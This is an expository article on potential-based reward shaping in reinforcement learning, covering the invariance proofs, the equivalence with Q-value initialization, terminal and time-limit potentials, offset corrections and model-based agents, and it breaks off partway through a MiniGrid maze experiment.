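# Potential-based reward shaping with expert-supplied and transferred potential functions

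## What potential-based shaping is and what it guarantees

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to those of the task so that the program finds good behaviour sooner. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a restricted form, potential-based reward shaping (PBRS), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns every situation a number, its potential, that roughly measures how promising it is. The extra reward for a step is the change in potential, with a small correction for discounting. They proved that the best behaviour with these extra rewards is also the best behaviour without them. The potential usually comes from an expert who knows the task or from earlier learning on a related one.

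### Sparse rewards and a bicycle that went in circles

The learning program, or agent, faces a task modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if the agent earns it on the first step from now, 0.9 on the second, and 0.81 on the third. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

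V*(s) is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterward. An agent that had Q* could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q*(s, a) in each state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of Q*, called Q-values, and updates one entry after every step.

Learning is slow when the reward is sparse, meaning that it is the same almost everywhere and differs only on success or failure. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, write such a reward as one number for reaching the goal and another for every other step. The agent's table holds no information about where the goal is until the agent first reaches the goal by chance, which may take a very long time in a large task.

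Animal trainers have the same problem, since a dog that gets a treat only for fetching its owner's slippers may never get one. In *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) describes a solution, which is to reward the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A trainer can adjust the rewards as the dog improves, but the designer of a program usually specifies the extra rewards in advance, and the agent then learns whatever behaviour collects the most of them.

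Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for ...". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest, so every additional lap increased its total reward.

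Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, simplifies the bicycle example to a row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. A move right then gives 2 and the move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip. By repeating the trip forever, it can collect more than any finite reward at the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move left fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus. Klassen does this by giving the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding to each move's reward the new state's potential minus the old state's.

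### The formula and two proofs

In general, a potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, and the shaping reward for a step from state s to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

During training, the agent receives R + F, where R is the task's own reward (the base reward) and F is the shaping reward. The designer still judges the finished policy by R alone. Ng and colleagues proved policy invariance for potential-based shaping, meaning that adding F does not change the set of optimal policies.

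One proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. Suppose the agent passes through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Discounting each shaping reward by its place in the episode gives

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] = γ³Φ(x₃) − Φ(x₀).

When the discounted shaping rewards along a path are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Over T steps, this telescoping sum leaves γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends in a terminal state, the designer sets that state's potential to 0, so the first term is again zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(x₀), whichever route the agent took. Every policy loses the same constant from a given starting state, so shaping cannot change the order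 of the policies. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses the fact that the sum holds for each path to extend the argument to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

It also addresses the problem of the circling bicycle. An agent that follows a loop of L steps from state s back to s collects (γ^L − 1)Φ(s) in shaping rewards, which is close to zero when γ is close to 1. With negative potentials, this amount can be slightly positive, but the shaping rewards in the rest of the episode cancel it because the total must equal −Φ(x₀). Khabibullaev and Dandekar compare this with a one-sided bonus like the one Randløv and Alstrøm used, which rewards increases in potential but doesn't penalize decreases. On each lap of any loop where the potential varies, that bonus gives the agent half the sum of the absolute changes in potential, which is always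 positive.

The other proof starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again inside the maximum, which changes nothing:

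Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. So the quantity Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the task with reward R + F. That equation has only one solution (for γ below 1), and therefore

Q*(shaped) = Q* − Φ.

Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so subtracting it shifts all of that state's Q-values by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for the value of any policy, so a policy that is worse than the best one remains worse by exactly the same amount. This is useful in practice because most learning stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

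### A worked example, with the best possible potential

Suppose an agent can move left or right along a chain of two states and a goal, in the order s2, s1, goal. Moving left from s2 hits a wall and leaves the agent in s2. Reaching the goal earns 1, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to go right, so V*(s1) = 1 and V*(s2) = 0.9. These values can serve as the potential, with 0 at the goal.

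| Step | Base reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| s1 to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| s1 back to s2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| s2 into the wall | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |

Each correct step earns 0 in total and each mistake earns less than 0, so an agent in s2 can tell from a single step whether left or right is better. Without shaping, every action in s2 earns 0, and the agent can't tell which direction is better until it has found the goal.

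The telescoping sum also holds in this example. Going straight from s2 to the goal gives a return of 0.9 without shaping and 0 with it. A detour (right, back, right, right) reaches the goal two steps later, so its return without shaping is 0.729. With shaping, the detour's only nonzero reward is the −0.19 for moving back, which is discounted once to give a return of −0.171. Shaping lowers both returns by 0.9, the potential of s2.

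A good potential approximates V*. Someone who already had V* would not need to learn anything, so an expert, or a program that draws on earlier learning, has to supply the approximation. Ng and colleagues estimated V* from the distance to the goal in their grid experiments.

### A potential as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler explanation of what a potential does by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts from a table of Q-values and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora proved that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes the two tables by the same amount.

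The proof is by induction, and the chain illustrates it. When an agent with shaping and a table of zeros steps back from s1 to s2, its old entry is 0. Its new estimate is the reward of −0.19 plus 0.9 times the best entry for s2, which is also 0, so its error is −0.19. An unshaped agent whose table starts at Φ has an old entry of 1 for the same action. Its new estimate is a reward of 0 plus 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so its error is also −0.19. In general, the terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enter the shaped agent's error through its rewards and the unshaped agent's error through its initial table. If the two agents' updates have been equal so far, the next one is therefore equal too.

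The two Q-tables permanently differ by Φ(s), but this does not affect how most agents behave. Wiewiora calls a way of choosing actions advantage-based if it depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. The greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value, is advantage-based. So are the two usual rules for exploring: ε-greedy, which occasionally takes a random action, and soft-max, which takes actions with higher Q-values more often. Under any of these rules, the two agents choose their actions with identical probabilities.

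He therefore advised skipping the shaping rewards in tasks with a manageable list of states and writing the potential into the table instead. Shaping is still useful when there is no table, as when a neural network estimates the values, but the equivalence is also less certain there. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming it for arbitrary learning rules or nonlinear function approximation.

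### Is the potential form the only safe one?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the task's transitions and rewards, the potential form is the only additive shaping that is certain to be harmless, because any other F changes the optimal policy in at least one task. People often quote this result without the condition about the designer's knowledge. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.

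In a particular task, many rewards that are not potential-based may also leave the optimal policy unchanged. A penalty of 0.01 for hitting the wall in s2 matches no potential function, yet going right remains optimal in the chain. The same penalty could change the optimal policy in a task with the same states where pushing at the wall sometimes opened a short cut. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which is larger than the set of potential-based ones. Bahrpeyma reviews several newer methods that use this extra freedom, for example by adding an exploration bonus and subtracting all of it before the episode ends. These methods need assumptions about the episodes or the learner. PBRS needs no assumptions about how the task works, which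 makes it attractive to someone whose knowledge of the task is partial or wrong.

### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γ^T Φ(x_T). If this term differs between endings, it can change which ending is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an exit with base reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other leads to an exit with base reward 100 and potential 10. The second exit is better under the base rewards, but the shaped rewards are γ × 1000 for the first and 100 + γ × 10 for the second. At γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, and the first exit has the higher shaped reward for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of both exits to 0 restores the rewards to 0 and 100.

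In his conference slides, Grześ lists three versions of the rule, and only the third works. The 1999 paper required the shaping reward to be zero on steps out of a goal state, which leaves the step into it unchanged. His own 2010 doctoral thesis set the shaping reward to zero on the step into the goal, but this only moves the fault back by one state. Suppose a corridor leads to each exit, the wrong corridor has potential 1000 and the right one has potential 10, and the last step gets no shaping reward. The agent then still collects 900 for entering the wrong corridor and a total of 99 for taking the right one. The third version keeps the shaping reward on the last step and computes it with Φ = 0 at the exit, which subtracts whatever potential the agent still holds. The wrong route then totals 900 − 900 = 0 and the right one 9 + 81 = 90, the same as without shaping.

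Setting the potential to 0 at terminal states matters more when the potential is learned from data than when it is written by hand. A formula such as minus the distance to the goal is already 0 at the goal, though not at other terminal states such as a crash. A learned function will give terminal states arbitrary values unless the programmer overrides them.

Researchers disagree about whether the potential must be 0 when an episode stops because time has run out. Müller and Kudenko hold that it must. They reason that in the next transition the agent normally gives back the potential it has gained, but after a cut-off there is no next transition. Grześ likewise treats a state as terminal if a fixed number of steps runs out there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set Φ to 0 only at real endings and compute it as usual at the time limit. They accept a small error from the leftover term, which is at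 most about 0.04 times the largest potential with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps. With a limit of 50 steps, the factor would be about 0.6.

The answer seems to depend on what the learning algorithm does with the last state. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, after which no further rewards exist, from truncation, where an external time limit stops an agent that could have continued. After a truncation, the algorithm usually adds an estimate of the last state's value, as if the agent would continue. An agent that drives laps then learns to keep racing instead of planning for an exact number of laps. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents without this estimate failed to learn the policy that was optimal without a time limit in a small grid task.

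If the algorithm adds such an estimate, the estimate is for the shaped task and already contains −Φ(x_T), which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to 0 at the cut-off would then introduce an error. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a true ending, nothing cancels the term, and Müller and Kudenko's rule is correct. A programmer who takes the rule from one paper and the algorithm from another can easily end up with a mismatch.

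### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

One common extension of Φ(s) is a state-action potential Φ(s, a), which rates an action in a state. It suits an expert who can give advice such as "brake here". The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. By the same algebra as before, the shaped values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because the subtracted amount now differs between actions, the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses an action.

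A dynamic potential changes during training, for instance because the agent is still learning it. Earlier proofs assumed that the potential of a state stays fixed, as Devlin and Kudenko point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). They showed that invariance survives if the formula uses each potential as it stood at the moment the agent was in that state:

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s),

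where Φ_old is the potential when the agent leaves s and Φ_new the potential when it arrives in s′. The sum then telescopes as before, down to the first potential of the first state. Bahrpeyma adds a warning for agents that store past transitions and learn from them again later: updating the arrival term of a stored step and leaving its departure term old breaks the cancellation. Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over to dynamic potentials. A starting guess cannot stand in for advice that keeps changing.

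### What the guarantee leaves open

All these results concern which policy is best. There is far less theory about how soon an agent finds that policy. Bahrpeyma lists a few partial results, including one by Laud and DeJong, who measure how many decisions separate an action from the next informative reward. When shaping keeps that number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

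A potential can also slow learning down. Parr notes that a terrible one makes the agent waste its exploration, but is reassured that the optimal policy stays the same. This is less reassuring given Wiewiora's equivalence, which makes a bad potential the same as a bad starting guess. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, starting values below the true ones can make learning time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, so learning may take longer than any experiment can run.

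Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave Φ = V* to an agent that had to cross a 25 × 25 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and varied only the initial Q-value. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent found a short route quickly but took many more steps to converge, because untried actions had the same value as those already found to be optimal. Changing the initial value by 0.01 removed this delay. Agents that started from 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

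This happens because the first update to each table entry raises it if the total reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value and lowers it otherwise. In the chain, where going right is always the optimal policy, γ = 0.9 and a table full of ones give a threshold of 0.1. A correct step earns 0, so the agent lowers its value, as it would for a mistake, and has to try all the alternatives. With a table full of minus ones, the threshold is −0.1. Hitting the wall in s2 earns −0.09, which is just above the threshold, so the agent raises the value of that action and keeps hitting the wall until a random move takes it elsewhere.

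## Distance to the goal on an open grid

A grid without obstacles is the easiest case for an expert. Every move that shortens the distance to the goal is a good one, so distance alone ranks the states correctly. Ng and colleagues (1999) tested potential-based shaping on open grids. Later experiments on similar grids showed that a potential can rank all states correctly and still slow the agent's learning if its scale or offset does not fit the base reward and the starting Q-values.

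### The experiments of 1999

In the basic experiment, which Klassen describes in his slides, the agent started in one corner of a square grid and had to reach the opposite corner. It could try to move north, south, east or west. Each attempt succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise sent the agent in a random direction. Every step gave a reward of −1 and there was no discounting (γ = 1), so V* was minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

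Ng and colleagues estimated that number from the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the agent and the goal. In most cells the random moves bring no progress on average, because two of the four directions lead closer and two lead away. An agent that heads for the goal therefore gains about 0.8 cells per step, which gives

Φ0(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8.

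Opposite corners of a 10 × 10 grid are 18 cells apart, so a start in the corner opposite the goal would have a potential of −22.5. To write this function, the expert has to know where the goal is and how often moves fail.

They compared agents without shaping, with Φ0, and with 0.5Φ0. Agents learned fastest with Φ0 and slowest without shaping. The halved potential still helped, although its values were far from V*. The average total reward for one attempted move suggests why the two potentials differed. These figures hold for cells away from the edges and from the goal's row and column:

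| Potential | Attempt to move closer | Attempt to move away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5Φ0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ0 | 0 | −2 |

With Φ0, the shaping reward for heading towards the goal cancels the step penalty on average. With 0.5Φ0, it cancels only half the penalty, so if the agent's Q-table starts at zero, the Q-value of a move towards the goal drops after the agent tries it. The agent then tries the other directions before returning to that one.

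### Flags in a fixed order

For a harder task, Ng and colleagues placed four numbered flags on the grid. The agent had to pick them up in order and then go to the goal, so the state had to include the number of flags already collected. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. They used a potential based on subgoals:

Φ0(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

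where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The goal itself counts as the fifth subgoal. The formula assumes that the five stretches are about equally long, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway along its current stretch. The potential is −0.9t before the first flag and rises by 0.2t with each flag, up to −0.1t.

This potential requires less knowledge than one based on distance. The expert has to know how many flags there are and roughly how long the whole task takes, but not where the flags are. However, the agent gets no help between flags, where the potential is constant and the shaping reward is zero. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ1, which led to the fastest learning. Φ0 was again better than no shaping.

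Both experiments used γ = 1. With γ = 0.95, the flag potential would give an agent a shaping reward of 0.045t for each step it wandered without finding the first flag. For t = 40, that is 1.8, which is more than the penalty for the step.

### Progress and the per-step term

Khabibullaev and Dandekar explain this kind of payment by splitting the shaping reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

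The part in brackets is the agent's progress. The remaining per-step term depends only on the state the agent arrives in. It is zero when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, it is a penalty if the potential is positive and a bonus if the potential is negative, and it applies even when the agent bumps into a wall.

In this set-up, the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, γ is 0.99, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps. An agent that never leaves the start receives a shaping reward of 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a full episode. One that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives about 1.1, of which 1 is for its progress and about 0.1 comes from the per-step term. Discounting reverses the order, giving the idle agent about 0.96 and the successful one 1. The guarantee applies to these discounted totals over whole episodes, but many algorithms learn from single steps or short stretches.

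Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, studied the same effect in a corridor, which is the simplest open grid. He compared two potentials based on the distance d to the goal. The negative one was −d, and the positive one was the largest distance minus d. They rank the states identically and differ by a constant. These are some of the shaping rewards he calculated for a corridor with a largest distance of 16 and γ = 0.9, for moves between a cell and its neighbour one step closer to the goal:

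| Distance of the farther cell | Positive: step closer | Positive: step back | Negative: step closer | Negative: step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −1.9 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −2.4 | 1.1 | −0.8 |

The positive potential penalizes good steps near the goal, and the negative one rewards bad steps far from it. Every entry for the negative potential is higher than its counterpart by 1.6, which is (1 − γ) times the difference of 16 between the two potentials. Grześ showed that the negative potential gives every step a shaping reward of the right sign only up to a distance of γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 cells for γ = 0.9 and 999 for γ = 0.999.

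He then trained agents with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, in corridors where a fifth of the moves went the wrong way. With γ = 1, the two potentials worked equally well. With γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 1 per step, the negative potential worked better in a corridor of 32 cells. At 40 cells, agents with the negative potential began to take very long routes after about 200 episodes, and in longer corridors they did not converge at all. This fits the arithmetic, since with these settings the shaping reward for a step away from the goal exceeds the step penalty once the agent is over 40 cells away. An agent whose table starts at zero treats that step as a good move and repeats it.

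In a second set of runs, the only base reward was a 1 at the goal. In a corridor of 128 cells, agents with the positive potential did better at first than agents without shaping, but later did significantly worse.

Leaving γ out of the formula removes the per-step term. When Grześ tried this, both potentials worked in corridors of 40 and 128 cells, but he also proved that the change can alter the optimal policy. Suppose the only base reward is 1 at the goal, and the potential is 2 in the cell beside the goal and 0 at the goal. Without γ, the last step gives 1 − 2 = −1 and bumping into the wall gives 0, so the best policy is to stay beside the goal forever. With γ = 0.95 in the formula, each bump gives 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.1. Bumping forever then gives a discounted total of −2, so taking the last step, which still gives −1, is better.

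### When a good step raises its Q-value

Müller and Kudenko turned these observations into conditions on the first update of each Q-value. Suppose every entry of the table starts at Q_init and the ordinary step reward is r. As in the chain of two states, the first update raises an entry if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init.

The total reward must be above the threshold for steps to a state with a higher potential, below it for the reverse steps, and no higher than the threshold for steps that leave the agent in place. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest Q-value will then repeat moves that raise the potential and drop the others after one try.

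With F split into its two parts, the condition for a good step becomes

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)(Q_init + Φ(s′)) − r.

The right-hand side is the threshold that the progress must exceed. It should be smaller than the progress made by one good step, but not negative, because then standing still would count as a good move. The ranking of the states affects only the left-hand side.

In an example 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.95, the base reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the value table starts at zero. The potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, 48 steps away. Each step toward the goal raises the potential by 1/48, or about 0.021, but discounting subtracts 0.05 × Φ(s′) from the shaping reward. The two amounts are equal when Φ(s′) is 20/48, or about 0.42. On a direct route, the first 19 steps therefore earn a positive shaping reward and the 20th earns zero. Every later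 step earns a negative shaping reward, which only the last step offsets, with the base reward of 1.

Multiplying the potential by a constant doesn't help, because it raises the progress and the hurdle by the same factor. The last step also limits the scale, because the base reward has to outweigh the potential that the agent gives back at the goal. Müller and Kudenko also want every other ending to look bad. Together these conditions give

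r − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q_init,

where r_goal is the reward for reaching the goal. The potential can therefore vary by no more than r_goal − r, which is 1 in this example. If every step costs 1 and the goal brings nothing extra, no potential meets both conditions.

The derivation keeps the term γQ_init for the last step, although Q-learning normally gives terminal states a value of 0. Without that term, the bounds contain Q_init instead of (1 − γ)Q_init. The permitted range is equally wide either way, and the bounds are identical when the Q-table starts at zero.

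Grześ nevertheless found that a larger scale could help. He multiplied the shaping reward by factors from 0.1 to 10,000 in a corridor of 64 cells, with γ = 1 and a reward of −1 per step. Factors below 1 slowed learning and factors above 1 sped it up, until further increases made no difference. This is because the hurdle is exactly 1 when γ = 1 and the table is all zeros, and the unscaled potential rises by exactly 1 per cell, so any factor above 1 makes the rise larger than the hurdle. The corridor had only one exit, so a large potential could not favour a wrong ending. In two mazes, where the straight-line distance ignored the walls, large factors did harm, and agents in the harder maze did not reach the goal in a reasonable time when the factor was 10,000.

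### A potential that grows exponentially

The threshold that a step's increase in Φ must exceed includes the term (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which grows as the agent approaches the goal. A distance-based potential, however, rises by the same amount with each step toward the goal. Müller and Kudenko make the increases grow too by replacing Φ with e^Φ, where e is a base chosen by the designer. They used a base of 32 in all their experiments. If a step raises Φ by δ, it multiplies the new potential by 32^δ. With r = 0 and a table of zeros, the shaping reward is then positive whenever γ × 32^δ is greater than 1, regardless of where the agent is.

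On the 25 × 25 grid, each correct step multiplies the potential by 32^(1/48), or about 1.075. Multiplying this by γ = 0.95 gives 1.021, so every correct step before the last now has a positive shaping reward. Any base above about 11.7 would also make these rewards positive. Dividing the whole function by 32 keeps it below 1, as the bounds on the scale require, without changing the sign of any shaping reward.

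Grześ had found the same rule in another form. If a positive potential shrinks by a factor κ with each step away from the goal, the shaping rewards have the right signs as long as κ is at most γ. In this grid V* shrinks by exactly γ, so a correct step earns a shaping reward of zero.

The remedy is only partial, because although the rewards have the right sign, they are almost thirty times smaller near the start than near the goal. The designer also has to know the smallest change in Φ that matters. On a grid this is one cell, but in a task with continuous positions or speeds, changes can be arbitrarily small, and no base is large enough for all of them. For γ = 0.99 and a base of 32, an improvement of less than about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 still produces a negative shaping reward. An ordinary linear potential has a threshold of about 0.01 × Φ(s), so it rewards smaller improvements than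 this where Φ is below about 0.3.

Müller and Kudenko considered choosing the base during training from the smallest change observed so far. They left this for future work because the existing Q-values would no longer fit the new potential.

### Correcting the offset

The hurdle also contains Q_init and r, which have nothing to do with the expert's knowledge. Müller and Kudenko remove them by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

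Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r.

The shift adds b to the shaping reward of every step except one that ends the episode. In effect, it lowers Φ by Q_init and raises it by r/(1 − γ). Lowering Φ by Q_init cancels the starting values of a Q-table initialized at Q_init because, as Wiewiora showed, a potential acts as a starting guess for the Q-values. The shift is most useful with neural networks, whose initial values are hard to set directly.

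The second part can be very large. With γ = 0.95, a step reward of −1 and a table of zeros, b is 1 and the shift lowers the potential by 20, so a potential that ran from 0 to 1 now runs from −20 to −19. The value of walking forever with a reward of −1 per step is also −20. Ordinary steps look right because the shift adds 1 to the shaping reward, which cancels the step reward. But the potential is 0 where an episode ends, so the agent gets a shaping reward of 19 to 20 for ending it anywhere.

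This is harmless in the long run if episodes end only at the goal. But under Müller and Kudenko's rule for time limits, the agent gets the same reward for whatever cell it is in when time runs out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's rule would avoid this.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that a shift in the other direction, raising their potential by 1, turns the bonus for standing still into a penalty but reduces the reward for the final step by 1. They tested this shift in a maze.

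### Results on the grid and with neural networks

Müller and Kudenko tested the correction on a square grid with γ = 0.95 and a limit of 250 steps per episode. They started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1 and trained five agents per setting for 250,000 steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, agents reached the optimal policy only when the offset b matched the starting Q-values. The matching values of b are −0.05, 0 and 0.05. With the wrong offset, agents made no progress during training, even with a perfect distance function.

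With a reward of −1 for every step, the matching offset again gave the best results, but only in some runs, which converged very quickly. Others never converged because they got stuck moving in and out of a cell where the time limit had once ended an episode. Müller and Kudenko do not report how many runs failed this way. They suggest longer episodes, which give the agent a better chance of finding the real goal first. Some agents with the wrong offset began to improve late in training. Their initial values of zero were optimistic because every step gave a negative reward, so they tried all the actions systematically.

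They also trained deep Q-networks, in which a neural network replaces the table, on two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step, for up to 500 steps. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical, but it did not account for the other requirement, keeping the cart on its track. Agents with b = 0 or a negative b learned faster than unshaped agents and ended with better policies. With a positive b, performance stayed close to zero.

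The size of the shift explains this. The formula recommends b = −1, which raises the potential by 100 and gives the agent a large penalty for dropping the pole. With b = 1, the agent instead receives a reward of about 100 for dropping it. Otherwise, the exact value of b mattered little because the task was easy enough to learn without shaping.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Each step gives a reward of −1, and episodes are cut off after 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it turns around. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 learned to solve the task reliably, and b = 1, the value from the formula, led to the best policies. The runs varied little. Although b = 1 lowers the potential by 100 here, none appeared to get stuck at the cut-off, as happened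 on the grid. Müller and Kudenko do not explain the difference.

In both tasks they ignored the networks' initial Q-values, which were mostly between −1 and 1. Correcting for them would have changed b by at most about 0.01. These experiments therefore support the correction for the step reward, but only the grid provides evidence for the Q_init correction.

### Potentials for an agent that plans

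The agents above explore partly by making random moves. A model-based agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards of its task and plans with them. *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2009) describes a standard example called R-max. R-max assumes that an action in a given state leads to the highest possible return until it has tried the action there a fixed number of times, and it always takes the action that looks best in its plan. This optimism leads the agent to try what it has not yet tried and guarantees that the number of poor steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

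Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted shaping to model-based agents in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To keep R-max's guarantee, they required the potential to be admissible, meaning that it never underestimates the true value (Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) in every state). The term comes from search algorithms, where an admissible estimate never exceeds the real cost of reaching the goal.

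Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because the agent makes no random moves. Suppose it knows a 12-step route, and an untried area contains an 8-step route. If the agent values the untried area at −15, it never goes there, so it never learns that the value is wrong. If it values the area at −5, it goes there, finds the shorter route and corrects the estimate.

On the 1999 grid, the negative Manhattan distance is admissible because the agent needs at least that many steps to reach the goal. Dividing it by 0.8 brings the potential closer to V* but may make it inadmissible. Grzes and Kudenko generalize the idea to tasks with no known distance formula. They compute the potential in a simplified model where every move is possible and always succeeds. Since the model leaves out walls and slips, its values are at least as high as the true ones.

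Grześ argued in 2017 that admissibility is unnecessary and that the requirement rests on a term Asmuth and colleagues had added by mistake. In R-max's plan, a route stops at the first unknown state, which therefore works like a terminal state. By the telescoping sum, shaping changes the planned return of an N-step route by γ^N Φ(x_N) − Φ(x₀). If the unknown states have potentials of zero or more, shaping can't make any of them less attractive relative to the unshaped plan. Grześ proved that this condition is enough to preserve the optimism, provided that known terminal states have potential 0.

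The condition a designer needs seems to depend on how the program values unknown states. If the program replaces the maximum return with the potential, an underestimate can keep the agent from trying a good route, so the potential has to be admissible. If the program adds the potential to the maximum return, as in Grześ's formula, all unknown states stay attractive and the potential mainly changes the order in which the agent visits them.

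Even on an open grid, a potential can satisfy one of the two conditions but not the other. The potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the 25 × 25 grid is never negative, so it satisfies Grześ's condition. It is not admissible, because it gives the starting cell a potential of 0, below the true value of 0.95^47, or about 0.09.

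## Distance to the goal in a maze with walls and lava

When a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the agent may have to move away from the goal to reach it, so straight-line distance no longer ranks the states correctly. To measure how much this matters, Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained some agents with a potential based on straight-line distance, some with a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles, and some without shaping. They compared these three groups on two tasks and with two fields of view, and tested a few other rewards in only some of these settings. They ran each of the 16 combinations of reward and setting with 10 random seeds, for 160 runs in total. They registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests of each experiment before running it.

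### Two tasks and a limited view

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner, six columns and six rows away. A line of obstacles with a single opening separates the two corners. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode. Every episode has a new map, so the agent can't memorize a route.

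The base reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324), or about 0.96 for a 16-step route. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as MiniGrid's standard reward. An agent gets 0 if it steps into lava or runs out of time, here after 324 steps. The base reward alone therefore gives an agent that can't find the goal no incentive to avoid lava.

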